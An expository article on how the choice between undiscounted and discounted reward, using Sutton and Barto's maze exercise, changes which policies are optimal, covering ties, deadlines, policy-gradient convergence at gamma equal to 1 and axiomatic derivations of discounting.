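# Undiscounted and discounted reward in reinforcement learning: how the choice changes which behaviour is optimal

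## The maze example and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent is never told which action is correct, so it must use the rewards to find a way of acting that brings in as much reward as possible.

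Telling an agent to collect as much reward as possible leaves open how to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The designer could count every reward at full value, count later rewards for less, or perhaps take the average reward per step. Two designers can put the same robot in the same building and reward it for the same things, yet set it different tasks because they add up the rewards differently.

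Exercise 3.7 in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard introduction to the field, describes a robot being trained to run a maze. The designer gives it a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, treats each run through the maze as a separate attempt, and sets the robot to maximise its expected total reward. After some training, the robot is "showing no improvement in escaping from the maze". Sutton and Barto ask what has gone wrong and whether the designer effectively told the robot what to achieve. The second question draws on their earlier point in the chapter that designers use the reward to tell the robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it.

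They print no answer beside the exercise, but a few pages earlier they mention that maze tasks often use a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which encourages the agent to get out quickly. *Exercise Solutions*, published by a reader, brycechen1849, suggests either making later rewards count for less or deducting 0.01 for every step in the maze.

The exercise combines two problems. The first is about learning, because a robot that has never found the exit has received only zero rewards and so has nothing to learn from. A robot with a perfect map would not have this problem. The second is about which behaviour counts as optimal. Even if the robot has the map and unlimited time to compute, a quick escape is no better than a slow one under the designer's instructions, since both earn a total reward of 1. Stating this second problem exactly requires some terms.

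### A maze with fixed numbers

A robot starts at a maze junction with three openings. One opens onto a short corridor, and a robot that takes it enters the exit on step 4. Another opens onto a long corridor to the same exit, which the robot enters on step 10. The third leads to an alcove one step away, from which the robot can only step back to the junction, and it can repeat this loop for ever. Inside the corridors the robot can only move towards the exit. Every move in the maze succeeds.

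This maze is a small **Markov decision process** (MDP), which models an environment using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The fifteen states are the places where the robot can stand: the start, three cells in the short corridor, nine in the long one, the alcove and the exit. The robot has three actions at the start and one everywhere else. For each state and action, an MDP gives the probability of every combination of next state and reward. In this maze, those probabilities are all 0 or 1.

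"Markov" means that these probabilities can depend only on the current state and action. A robot back at the start after forty laps of the loop therefore has the same prospects as a robot on its first step. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the exit locked after twenty steps, the state would have to include the number of steps taken as well as the robot's position.

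A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot has a choice only at the start, so a policy for this maze consists of three probabilities that sum to 1. Three policies involve no chance: always take the short corridor, always take the long one, and always take the loop. Under the last, the robot never leaves the maze, because the rule depends only on the state and so sends it into the alcove every time it returns to the start. "Go round twice and then leave" is not a policy in this sense, because the robot would have to remember how many laps it has done. A policy that uses chance can still make the robot go round before leaving. If the robot tosses a fair coin each time it is at the start, taking the loop on heads and the short corridor on tails, it makes one lap on average before it leaves.

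An **episode** is one run, from the start until the robot enters a **terminal state**, where the run ends and rewards stop. The exit is the only terminal state here. Sutton and Barto treat the terminal state as one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. A run of four steps then becomes an endless sequence of rewards that are all zero after the fourth, so the same formula covers both a robot that leaves and one that circles forever.

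That formula defines the **return**, the single number obtained by adding up the rewards of one run. Write R₁ for the reward on the first step, R₂ for the reward on the second, and so on. The return is then

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where γ (gamma) is the **discount factor**, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate; the two names mean the same thing.) With γ = 1 there is no discounting and the return is the plain total. With γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. Whenever γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed bounds, the sum is finite even for a run that never ends. At γ = 1 that guarantee disappears, and the usual substitute is to require that the episode is sure to end.

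Suppose now that the only reward is +1 on entering the exit. If the robot arrives on step T, the return is γ^(T−1). The exponent is T − 1 because discounting begins with the second reward. At γ = 0.9, the short corridor yields 0.9³ = 0.729 and the long one 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387. Discounting the first reward as well would give 0.656 and 0.349, but it would multiply every return by the same factor γ, so the ranking of routes would not change.

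A return belongs to a single run, and when a policy involves chance, returns can differ between runs. The **value** of a state, written V, is the expected return from that state under a given policy. For example, if a coin toss decides between the two corridors and γ is again 0.9, each run returns either 0.729 or 0.387, so the value of the start is their average, about 0.558.

The **action value**, Q, is the expected return from taking a given action first and following the policy from then on. Under the same coin-tossing policy, Q at the start is 0.729 for the short corridor and 0.387 for the long one. Entering the alcove returns the robot to the start after two steps without reward. The coin toss there is worth 0.558, so the alcove's action value is 0.9² × 0.558, or about 0.452. This is higher than the long corridor's value because the detour takes only two steps and the robot can still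 take the short corridor afterwards.

An **optimal policy** is one whose expected return, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy. Sutton and Barto note that every MDP with finitely many states, actions and rewards has at least one. If there are several, they share the same values, written V* and Q*. With +1 at the exit and γ = 0.9, V* at the start is 0.729. The Q* values there are 0.729 for the short corridor, 0.590 for the alcove and 0.387 for the long corridor. An action is optimal when its Q* equals the state's V*, so the short corridor is the only optimal choice at the start. When two actions tie for the highest Q*, an optimal policy may take either or split its probability between them in any proportion.

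Which behaviour is optimal depends on how reward is counted. Optimality is also a property of the task, so a behaviour can be optimal even if a particular learner never finds it. Sutton and Barto observe that agents can only approximate optimal behaviour in problems of realistic size.

### Two routes, scored three ways

The table shows the return for the two corridors under three formulations. **Goal reward** gives a reward of +1 for reaching the exit and 0 on every other step. **Step cost** gives a reward of −1 on every step, up to and including the step through the exit.

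| Formulation | Short route (exit on step 4) | Long route (exit on step 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.387 |
| Step cost, γ = 1 | −4 | −10 |

Every row uses the same maze, with the same walls, moves and corridor lengths, and only the way of scoring a route differs. Strictly, rewards are part of an MDP's definition, so the step-cost row describes a different MDP on the same maze. Returns can be compared within a row but not between rows. A return of 0.729 in one row is not worse than a return of 1 in another, and a return of −4 does not indicate failure. The relevant comparison is whether the two routes have different returns within a row and, if so, which return is higher.

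*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calls the two reward schemes "goal-reward" and "action-penalty" and traces the comparison to a 1993 analysis of learning speed by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons. Koenig and Simmons later proved, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, that penalizing each action is enough to make some goal-finding problems tractable for standard algorithms. So researchers had a reason to penalize steps other than ranking short routes above long ones.

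Engineers who plan routes for robots usually minimise costs, while reinforcement learning maximises rewards. The difference is mostly one of sign, so the short corridor's return of −4 is equivalent to a cost of 4. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that replacing each cost with a reward of the opposite sign leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided the objective is linear in the individual costs. Plain totals, discounted totals and long-run averages all meet that condition.

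The choice of criterion also matters in environments other than the maze. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an environment where the only decision is which of three branches to take at the start. One branch soon reaches a steady income of 2 per step, another takes longer to reach 10 per step, and the last takes slightly longer still to reach 11. If only the next five steps count, the branches are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the income of 2 is best. With endless time and γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the income of 10 is slightly better than the income of 11. Lowering γ to 0.2 makes the income of 2 best again. If the criterion is the average reward per step over the long run, the income of 11 is best, because the initial delay has no effect on an endless average. Each of the three criteria can therefore favour a different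 branch in the same environment, and Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that the criterion must be chosen carefully in any application.

For tasks with a goal to reach, like the maze, the literature contains five main ways of counting reward. The simplest is to use only the undiscounted total. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses almost the same example as the textbook exercise, a navigation task with +1 on success, and notes that an agent maximising this total has no incentive to arrive sooner. Discounting provides an incentive because each extra step reduces the value of the final reward. Giving a negative reward for every step does so more directly.

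We can also compare policies by their average reward per step over the long run. In the maze, this means returning the robot to the start after each escape so that the task continues. Georgiev and colleagues compare this average with the plain total and work out when both give the same optimal route, which is not always the case.

The remaining approach moves the discount factor toward 1 and keeps the policies that stay optimal as it gets closer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in tasks of limited length whose only reward is a pass-or-fail verdict at the end, these policies achieve the highest possible chance of success and, among all policies that achieve it, have the shortest average path.

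## Undiscounted total reward: every route that arrives is equally good

In a task that ends, there is a good argument for using the undiscounted total (γ = 1), because it is what the designer cares about. If each run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected total is the probability of success. Maximising it therefore maximises the success rate, which anyone can estimate by running the policy many times and counting successes.

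Feinberg, in the handbook survey *Total Reward Criteria*, calls the criterion natural when the number of steps is fixed, or varies but is finite on most runs. His examples include search problems and deciding when to stop. He also treats discounting as a special case of total reward. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance after each step that the rewards stop for good, so adding a state where those runs end turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one. The long corridor's return of 0.387 at γ = 0.9 is therefore the probability that a robot with a 10% chance of breaking down after every step would get through. If the real robot does not break down, 0.387 is not a probability of any event in its maze, and the designer needs another reason to discount.

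Delay may also be harmless. A mathematical proof that a program finds at five in the morning is as good as one it finds at two. Where delay does matter, the designer can add a penalty for each step, which makes the importance of time explicit and open to debate. On this view, designers should not penalise slowness by default. The weakness of this view is that designers often care about speed but forget to include it in the reward, as in the maze exercise from Sutton and Barto.

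### Deriving the tie

In the maze with goal reward, the robot can enter the exit at most once, because the episode ends there. With γ = 1, the return is therefore 1 if the robot ever reaches the exit and 0 if it never does. The number of steps doesn't affect the return, because it appears only as the exponent of γ, and 1 to any power is 1.

Because the return is always 1 or 0, its expectation is a probability:

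V(s) = the probability that the robot, starting from s, ever reaches the exit

under whatever policy it follows. V*(s) is the highest such probability that any policy achieves. No probability exceeds 1, so V*(s) = 1 in every state from which some policy is certain to arrive. In the maze that means every state except the exit itself, whose value is 0 because no reward follows it.

Q*(s, a) is the expected reward on the next step plus the expected V* of the state where the robot lands. This is 1 + 0 for a move into the exit and 0 + 1 for a move to any other state from which the robot can still reach the exit with certainty. Q* is therefore 1 for every action that keeps arrival certain. At the start of the maze, the short corridor, the long corridor and the alcove all have a Q* of 1, whereas their values all differed at γ = 0.9.

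A policy is **proper** if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1. Every proper policy in the maze has a value of 1, which is the maximum, so every proper policy is optimal. Nearly all policies are proper, since a policy is improper only if it always enters the alcove. A robot that picks an opening at random each time is optimal and takes 8 steps on average. A robot that enters the alcove 99 times out of 100, and otherwise takes the short corridor, is also optimal, although it makes 99 laps on average and leaves after an average of 202 steps.

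The same holds for a random walk in any finite maze, provided that the exit is reachable from every cell. If the maze has N cells, some sequence of at most N moves leads out from each cell, and a robot moving at random makes those moves with probability at least ε, for some ε > 0. The chance that it is still in the maze after kN moves is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. So the random walk gets out with probability 1 and has the highest possible value without having learned anything. This partly explains why the robot shows no improvement. If it already gets out by chance on every run, its score is perfect and training cannot raise it.

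Slow routes and fast ones are equally good, so which one a robot takes depends on something outside the task, such as the order in which its program lists the actions.

### Any gain in the chance of success is worth any delay

The tie holds only between routes with the same chance of success. If the chances differ, the undiscounted agent takes the route with the higher chance, however long it is. Suppose the short corridor now has a pit that ends 2 runs in 1,000, so its value is 0.998. The long corridor now takes 10,000 more steps than the short one but loses only 1 run in 1,000, so its value is 0.999. The agent takes the long corridor, accepting 10,000 extra steps to raise its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. It would make the same choice if the long corridor took ten million extra steps, even for a thousandth of that gain.

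Only permanent failures lower the chance of success. If the pit is replaced with a stiff door that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening on each push, and the robot can push any number of times, it needs 1,000 pushes on average but is certain to get through eventually. The corridor with the door therefore has a value of 1, the same as a clear corridor. The robot gains nothing by taking even one extra step to avoid the door, although it would walk 10,000 steps to lower its risk of falling into a pit.

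For a spacecraft that gets one attempt at a landing, this ranking may be just what the designer wants, because delay matters little compared with losing the craft. For a delivery robot, the ranking becomes absurd once the delay is long enough. The undiscounted total doesn't define how much extra time a higher chance of success is worth, so a designer who wants to limit the delay has to add that limit.

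### Deadlines

One way to add it is a time limit. If the episode ends after H steps whether or not the robot has arrived, the return is 1 only if the robot arrives within H steps, and the value becomes the probability that it does. This is a different objective, even though γ is still 1 and the rewards are unchanged.

In the original maze, H = 9 rules out the long corridor, which takes 10 steps, but still gives the robot no reason to hurry. It can go round the loop twice and leave on step 8 with the same total reward. With H = 20, there is time for eight laps before taking the short corridor, or five before taking the long one. With H = 3, no policy succeeds, so all of them tie at 0. A deadline separates runs that finish in time from runs that do not, but the runs within each group still tie.

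If the state includes the number of steps left, entering the alcove is optimal as long as at least six remain, two for the lap and four for the short corridor. A robot without a clock can't tell when to stop taking laps. If it tosses a fair coin between the alcove and the short corridor under H = 20, it fails when the first nine tosses all send it into the alcove. This happens on average once in 512 runs, so the robot's value is about 0.998, and going straight to the short corridor is strictly better.

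A deadline also favours speed when moves can fail, because arriving earlier leaves time for more attempts. Suppose the exit has a door, each push has a 0.5 probability of opening it, and H = 12. By the short corridor, the robot has time for nine pushes, on steps 4 to 12, and gets out with probability 0.998. By the long corridor, it has time for only three and gets out with probability 0.875. With H = 100, both probabilities are so close to 1 that the short corridor has almost no advantage, and the robot would take the long one for almost any gain in safety.

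Programmers often cap the length of a run to stop a stuck agent from using up computing time. If a run that hits the cap scores 0, they have also set a deadline, even if they didn't intend one.

### Optimal values without arrival

Without a deadline, a robot that always takes an action with the highest Q* can still earn nothing. The alcove's Q* is 1 because a robot that steps into it can step back out, take either corridor and collect its reward. But that value is the total reward only if the robot behaves optimally afterwards. Suppose the robot breaks ties by list order, and the alcove comes first in the list. It enters the alcove, returns to the start, where all three actions still have a Q* of 1, and enters the alcove again. An optimal policy might make any one of these moves, but the robot repeats them forever and its total reward is 0. At γ = 0.9, a robot following the same rule goes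 straight down the short corridor.

A related flaw can affect value iteration, the usual method for computing the values, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of next reward and next value. At γ = 1, if the start and the alcove both begin with a value of 5, each update gives each state the other's 5, so both stay at 5 forever, although no run can return more than 1. As Feinberg notes, when rewards are never negative, value iteration that begins from zero converges because the values can only rise. In the maze, the start reaches its correct value of 1 after four rounds, but a robot that picks its actions from the correct values can still loop.

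David Blackwell's *Positive Dynamic Programming* (1967) deals with problems in which no reward is negative, such as the maze under goal reward. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) starts from Blackwell's later result that if such a problem has countably many states and an optimal policy exists, then there is also an optimal policy whose choices depend only on the current state. The robot can therefore do as well as possible without counting its laps, but it still has to choose correctly among the tied actions.

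For that, the theory adds a second requirement to the one about Q*. Feinberg credits Dubins and Savage, and also Hordijk, with a pair of conditions, "conserving and equalizing", that are necessary and sufficient for a policy to be optimal. A conserving policy takes only actions with maximal Q*. Under such a policy no value is lost from one step to the next, so for any number of steps n

V*(s) = expected reward in the first n steps + expected V* of the state after n steps.

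As n increases, the first term on the right approaches the value of the policy. In a problem without negative rewards, the policy is therefore optimal exactly when the second term shrinks to zero, which is called the equalizing condition. For a robot that always takes the alcove, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1 for every n, because its reward is always still to come. For the robot that enters the alcove 99 times in 100, the second term is the probability that it is still in the maze after n steps, which goes to zero.

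Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* explains at length how to identify optimal policies in its chapter on total reward. In the maze, the two conditions together let the robot choose freely among the tied actions as long as it is sure to arrive. With discounting, the second term is multiplied by γⁿ, so it goes to zero as n grows if the rewards are bounded, and the first condition is enough.

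Researchers in agent foundations, the study of how idealised reasoning agents ought to work, call a similar failure the procrastination paradox. Suppose that pressing a button once, at any time, achieves the goal, and that an agent presses it only if it cannot prove that a later version of itself will. Each version trusts the proofs of the next and concludes that it can wait, so none of them presses the button. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) traces this to incorrect reasoning in a formal model of agents that modify themselves. The looping robot makes no such error, because it really could leave later, but it lacks a rule that makes it leave at some point. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has an example closer to the maze, in which an agent can either tap a reservoir or maintain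 it for another step. An agent that assumes an endless future keeps maintaining it and never taps it. A known last step would end the waiting in each case.

### Policy gradients without a discount

The trap affects methods that first estimate Q* and then choose actions from it. Other methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They use the **policy gradient**, the derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters, to change those parameters in the direction that raises the return. Most proofs that these methods converge assume γ is below 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) proves convergence for γ = 1, the value developers now use when they train language models.

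The first example is a small MDP in which two things go wrong. In state s₁, the agent can stay for no reward or move to s₃ for a total reward of −1. In s₂, it can stay for no reward or move to s₄ for a total reward of +1. The best policy is to stay in s₁ forever and to leave s₂.

In s₁ the value is a discontinuous function of the policy. The optimal policy, staying for ever, is worth 0. An agent that leaves with any positive probability on each step, even one in a million, is certain to leave eventually, so its value is −1. Because the value jumps at the optimal policy, there is no slope there for a method that improves a policy by small steps to use. Discounting would smooth out the jump. At γ = 0.99, if the −1 is received on the move itself, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving on each step lowers the value by only about 0.09, and a smaller chance lowers it by less.

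State s₂ has the same problem as the alcove. Staying and leaving both have a Q* of 1, but an agent that always stays collects no reward. Lee and Ryu conclude that value iteration or Q-learning (a standard method that learns action values from experience) may fail to produce an optimal policy even if it approximates Q* well.

Their remedy is to consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. Many learning systems already do this because their last layer is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never outputs exactly 0. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if an agent that starts there is sure to come back, and transient if it may not. The restriction helps because the same moves are then possible under every allowed policy, so the same states are recurrent. Under these policies, the maze's exit is recurrent, since it leads only to itself,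 and the other fourteen states are transient. The start and the alcove become recurrent only if the robot always takes the loop, which is also when the value of the start drops from 1 to 0. In the four-state example, s₁ likewise turns from transient to recurrent at the policy where its value jumps.

The proofs also assume that, under every policy, the expected total of the positive rewards and the expected total of the negative rewards are both finite. Goal reward meets this condition because no run earns more than 1. A penalty for every step does not meet it in this maze, because a robot that loops forever accumulates an unlimited penalty. Lee and Ryu place their setting outside the standard classes of undiscounted problem, but Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* had already studied an equivalent condition, that the total absolute return is finite for every policy.

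It follows that the expected reward in a recurrent state is zero. The agent returns there endlessly, and any other figure would add up to an infinite total. All the reward that matters therefore comes from the transient states, which the agent is sure to leave for good at some point. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states and r the expected reward in each state, then

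V = r + Tr + T²r + … = (I − T)⁻¹ r.

The sum converges because the probability of still being in a transient state after n steps goes to zero. In the discounted theory, the powers of γ make the sum converge.

The usual formula for the policy gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, counting later visits for less. At γ = 1 that weight is undefined, because visits to recurrent states never stop. Lee and Ryu replace it with a "transient visitation measure", δ(s), the expected number of visits to each transient state. For a robot that picks among the three openings at random, δ is 1.5 for the start and 0.5 for the alcove and for each of the twelve corridor cells. These numbers add up to 8, the average length of a run, so δ is not a probability distribution, but it is always finite. With this replacement, the policy gradient theorem holds at γ = 1 for every policy that gives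 all actions positive probability:

∇V = Σₛ δ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q is the action value under the current policy, not the best one. An action's influence on the gradient therefore depends on its value and on how often the agent visits states where it can take that action.

Lee and Ryu then prove that two algorithms converge in problems small enough to give every action in every state its own parameter, when runs may begin in any state. *Projected policy gradient* uses the action probabilities as its parameters. After each gradient step, it moves to the nearest policy that gives every action a probability of at least α. The policy's value approaches the best possible under that limit, with an error bound proportional to 1/k after k updates. The bound can be very large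 in problems with many states and actions.

*Natural policy gradient* works with a softmax. Each update multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. No update lowers the value. With a fixed step size, the error again shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, but the rate does not depend on the number of states or actions. Step sizes that grow at the right pace cut the bound on the error by a constant factor with each update, but choosing them requires knowing how far the agent's visits will depart from the distribution of starting states. If the algorithm must estimate Q from sampled runs, the number of samples that guarantees an error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁵ with a fixed step size and as 1/ε² with growing ones.

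The value the algorithms converge to depends on the signs of the rewards. In general it is the highest value that can be approached by policies that give every action a positive probability, which may be below the true optimum. In s₁ it is −1, while the optimum is 0. When Lee and Ryu ran both algorithms on the four-state example, neither reached the optimum. If no reward is negative, the two values are equal, and natural policy gradient converges to V*. They checked this on two small grids with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere: FrozenLake, a slippery 4 × 4 grid where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise veers left or right, and CliffWalk, a 3 × 7 grid with a row of cells that end the run. Natural policy gradient reached the optimal value on both, while projected policy gradient stopped short of it, by less when α was smaller.

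The proofs do not yet cover neural networks that cannot represent every policy, or the plain softmax gradient, which lacks the natural gradient's correction. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) applies the division into recurrent and transient states to the average reward per step, where the recurrent states also matter because the agent continues to receive reward in them.

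Goal reward has no negative rewards, so the maze falls under the favourable case and the convergence guarantee applies, but the guarantee does not make the robot reach the goal sooner. Under any policy that gives each opening some probability, the robot is sure to reach the goal, so V is already 1 and Q is 1 for all three openings. The update multiplies each opening's probability by exp(ηQ), which is the same for all three, so the probabilities are unchanged after rescaling. A robot that starts out entering the alcove 99 times in 100 already has an optimal policy before its first update, and it will keep taking 202 steps on average however long it trains.

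## Discounted reward: arriving sooner is worth more

A robot that enters the alcove 99 times in 100 has a perfect score under the undiscounted total. At γ = 0.9, its value is about 0.037, compared with 0.729 for a robot that goes straight down the short corridor.

### Why only the shortest routes are optimal

Let d be the smallest number of steps in which the robot can reach the exit from where it stands. If every move succeeds and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, then

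V* = γ^(d−1)

and only the shortest routes achieve this value. To see why, take a run that enters the exit on step T. It returns γ^(T−1), and a run that never gets there returns 0. T cannot be less than d, and γ^(T−1) shrinks as T grows, so no run returns more than γ^(d−1). A shortest route returns exactly that amount. A policy's value is an average over its runs, and if none of them exceeds γ^(d−1), the average can equal γ^(d−1) only if the robot takes exactly d steps with probability 1.

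The proof works for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so robots with γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.001 have the same optimal routes. For any such γ, a detour has a strictly lower Q* than a shortest route, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest Q* can no longer get stuck in the loop. At γ = 0, every state more than one step from the exit has a value of 0, so the ties return.

In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove the same result for tasks with a single rewarding goal and use it to speed up training. An optimal agent takes no detours between rewards, so they penalise an agent for taking k steps to reach a place it could have reached in fewer. With this penalty, a standard policy gradient method needed less experience to learn several games and a simulated robot task.

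When the length of a route depends on chance, its discounted value depends on the spread of possible lengths as well as the average. A robot that tosses a fair coin between the two corridors takes 7 steps on average, and its value at γ = 0.9 is 0.558. A corridor that always took 7 steps would be worth only 0.531. The early arrivals gain more than the late ones lose, so the discounted robot prefers the coin toss. Sohn and colleagues account for this by measuring distance as the logarithm to base γ of the expected value of γ^T. By that measure the coin toss is about 6.5 steps long.

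### Two exits and the size of γ

With one exit, the size of γ doesn't affect the best route. Now suppose the long corridor leads to a different exit, worth 2, which the robot still enters on step 10. The short corridor's exit is still worth 1 on step 4. The return is 2γ⁹ for the far exit and γ³ for the near one, and these are equal when γ⁶ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.891. The near exit is better at γ = 0.85, by 0.614 to 0.463, and the far exit is better at γ = 0.9, by 0.775 to 0.729. Without discounting, the robot takes the larger reward however far away it is.

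The discount factor therefore sets how long the robot will wait for a larger reward. To double its reward, it will accept up to 6 extra steps at γ = 0.9, 68 at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999. The undiscounted total did not include this trade-off between delay and reward, which also applies to routes that differ in their risk of failure.

In a larger MDP, the best policy may change several times as γ rises. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, cite a 1966 result by Smallwood that the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout the interval. In the two-exit maze, the best policy changes only once, at γ = 0.891.

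### The case for discounting

The simplest reason to discount is that people often want things sooner. A parcel is worth more if it arrives today than next week, and money received today can earn interest. As Dewanto and Gallagher note, (1 − γ)/γ acts as an interest rate, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 11% per step. In such cases the discount factor is part of the task, and leaving it out would misstate what the designer wants.

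Discounting also describes a robot that may break down. Feinberg's equivalence between a discount factor and a chance of stopping takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that after every step the run ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot does, and that rewards received before then count in full. The robot collects the reward of step t only if the run has survived t − 1 chances to end, which has probability γ^(t−1). Its expected total is therefore

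E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

where each E[R] is the expected reward on that step if no breakdown occurs. This is the expected discounted return. If nothing else ends the run, it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In the two-exit maze, a robot should settle for the near exit if its risk of breaking down is above about 10.9% per step. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a fixed γ may misdescribe this risk if it depends on the state or the action. If the long corridor is damp and the short one dry, a single number does not fit both.

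There are also mathematical reasons to discount. If no reward is larger than r in size, a discounted return is never larger than r/(1 − γ) in size, even for a run that goes on forever. Value iteration also converges from any starting values, because each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. At γ = 1, the wrong values of 5 at the start and the alcove never changed. At γ = 0.9, they shrink by a tenth each round if every other state begins at zero, and both are correct after 20 rounds. At γ = 0.99 this takes 165 rounds, which is one reason designers are tempted to choose a lower γ than they think is right.

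Finally, a constant rate keeps plans consistent over time. If a ten-step passage leads to the junction in the two-exit maze, both exits are worth γ¹⁰ times as much at the start of the passage as at the junction, so the robot ranks them the same way in both places. Most other ways of weighting delay lack this property. If a reward on step t instead has weight 1/t, a form of hyperbolic discounting, then at the start of the passage the near exit is worth 1/14 and the far one 2/20, so the robot plans to take the far one. At the junction they are worth 1/4 and 2/10, so it takes the near one, even though it has learned nothing new.

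Combining two constant rates can cause the same reversal. Suppose one designer discounts at 0.5, another discounts at 0.9, and the robot maximises the average of their two returns. At the entrance, the robot prefers the far exit, by 0.135 to 0.127, but at the junction it prefers the near exit, by 0.427 to 0.389. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), combining such objectives consistently requires rewards that depend on more than the current state and action.

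### Which preferences lead to a discount factor

These arguments assume discounting and list its advantages. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, instead starts from conditions that any rational set of preferences should meet and derives the form of discounting that follows.

The preferences are about "prospects", each made up of a state and a policy to follow from there on. The first four of the seven axioms are the standard ones from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. They require, for example, that the agent never prefers each of two options to the other, and that mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change which one it prefers. Together, these four axioms guarantee a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The fifth axiom makes the agent indifferent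 between policies that would produce identical behaviour from its current state.

The remaining two are about time. *Dynamic consistency* requires an agent that has chosen its next action to rank the plans that could follow it the same way before and after taking it. The robot with weights of 1/t violates this. *Horizon continuity* requires that the value of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approach the value of following the first policy forever as n grows. The undiscounted maze violates this because looping in the alcove for n steps and then leaving is worth 1 however large n is, but looping forever is worth 0. With γ below 1, the value of looping for n steps and then leaving approaches 0 as n grows.

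From these axioms Pitis derives the equation

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

for taking action a in state s and following policy Π afterwards, where s′ is the next state. Dynamic consistency does most of the work. It implies that the utility before the action and the expected utility after it rank all later plans identically. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant. The constant is the reward R and the factor is the discount Γ. Since the argument treats each state and action separately, nothing makes Γ the same everywhere. It can even exceed 1 for some actions, as long as later rewards are discounted in the long run.

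A fixed γ is the special case where Γ is the same for every state and action. Pitis proves that preferences based on a fixed γ below 1 satisfy all seven axioms, as do undiscounted preferences in tasks that end. Preferences can also satisfy the axioms without being of either kind. In the counterexample, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the same path forever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Going down to the low path immediately has a utility of 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path. If the agent first stays on its path for one more step, these utilities fall to 70 and 60.

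With a fixed γ, the reward for a step on the middle path would have to be 70 − 80γ, and the reward for a step on the high path 60 − 70γ. The first exceeds the second by 10(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path forever would be worth more than staying on the high path forever. But the agent's utility is 0 for staying on the middle path forever and 50 for staying on the high path forever. No fixed γ fits these preferences, although they satisfy every axiom. Suitable rewards reproduce them exactly if Γ is 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 elsewhere.

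Pitis also shows how to keep a fixed γ by changing the rewards. For any γ below 1, there is exactly one reward function that gives the optimal policy and every action its correct utility:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the utility under the best policy. For example, suppose that a designer wants the larger exit regardless of delay but has to use γ = 0.5. With the alcove closed off, the formula pays 1 for every step towards the far exit and 2 for the last one, so that corridor is worth 2 from the start. The short corridor is worth 1, and the robot takes the long one. The difficulty is that the designer must already know U*, which is close to having solved the problem. And while the formula gets the best policy right, it may rank worse policies incorrectly, as in the cliff example. That matters for agents that never find the best policy.

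Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar result by adding one axiom to the four standard ones. Under this axiom, if one future is better than another, putting the same step in front of both multiplies the difference by a factor that depends only on that step. If this factor is always 1, the agent does not care which of two equally likely futures is delayed by a step, and the result is the undiscounted total. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting. Unlike Pitis, they limit the factor to the range from 0 to 1. In both accounts the preferences determine the discount, so the designer can't choose it separately.

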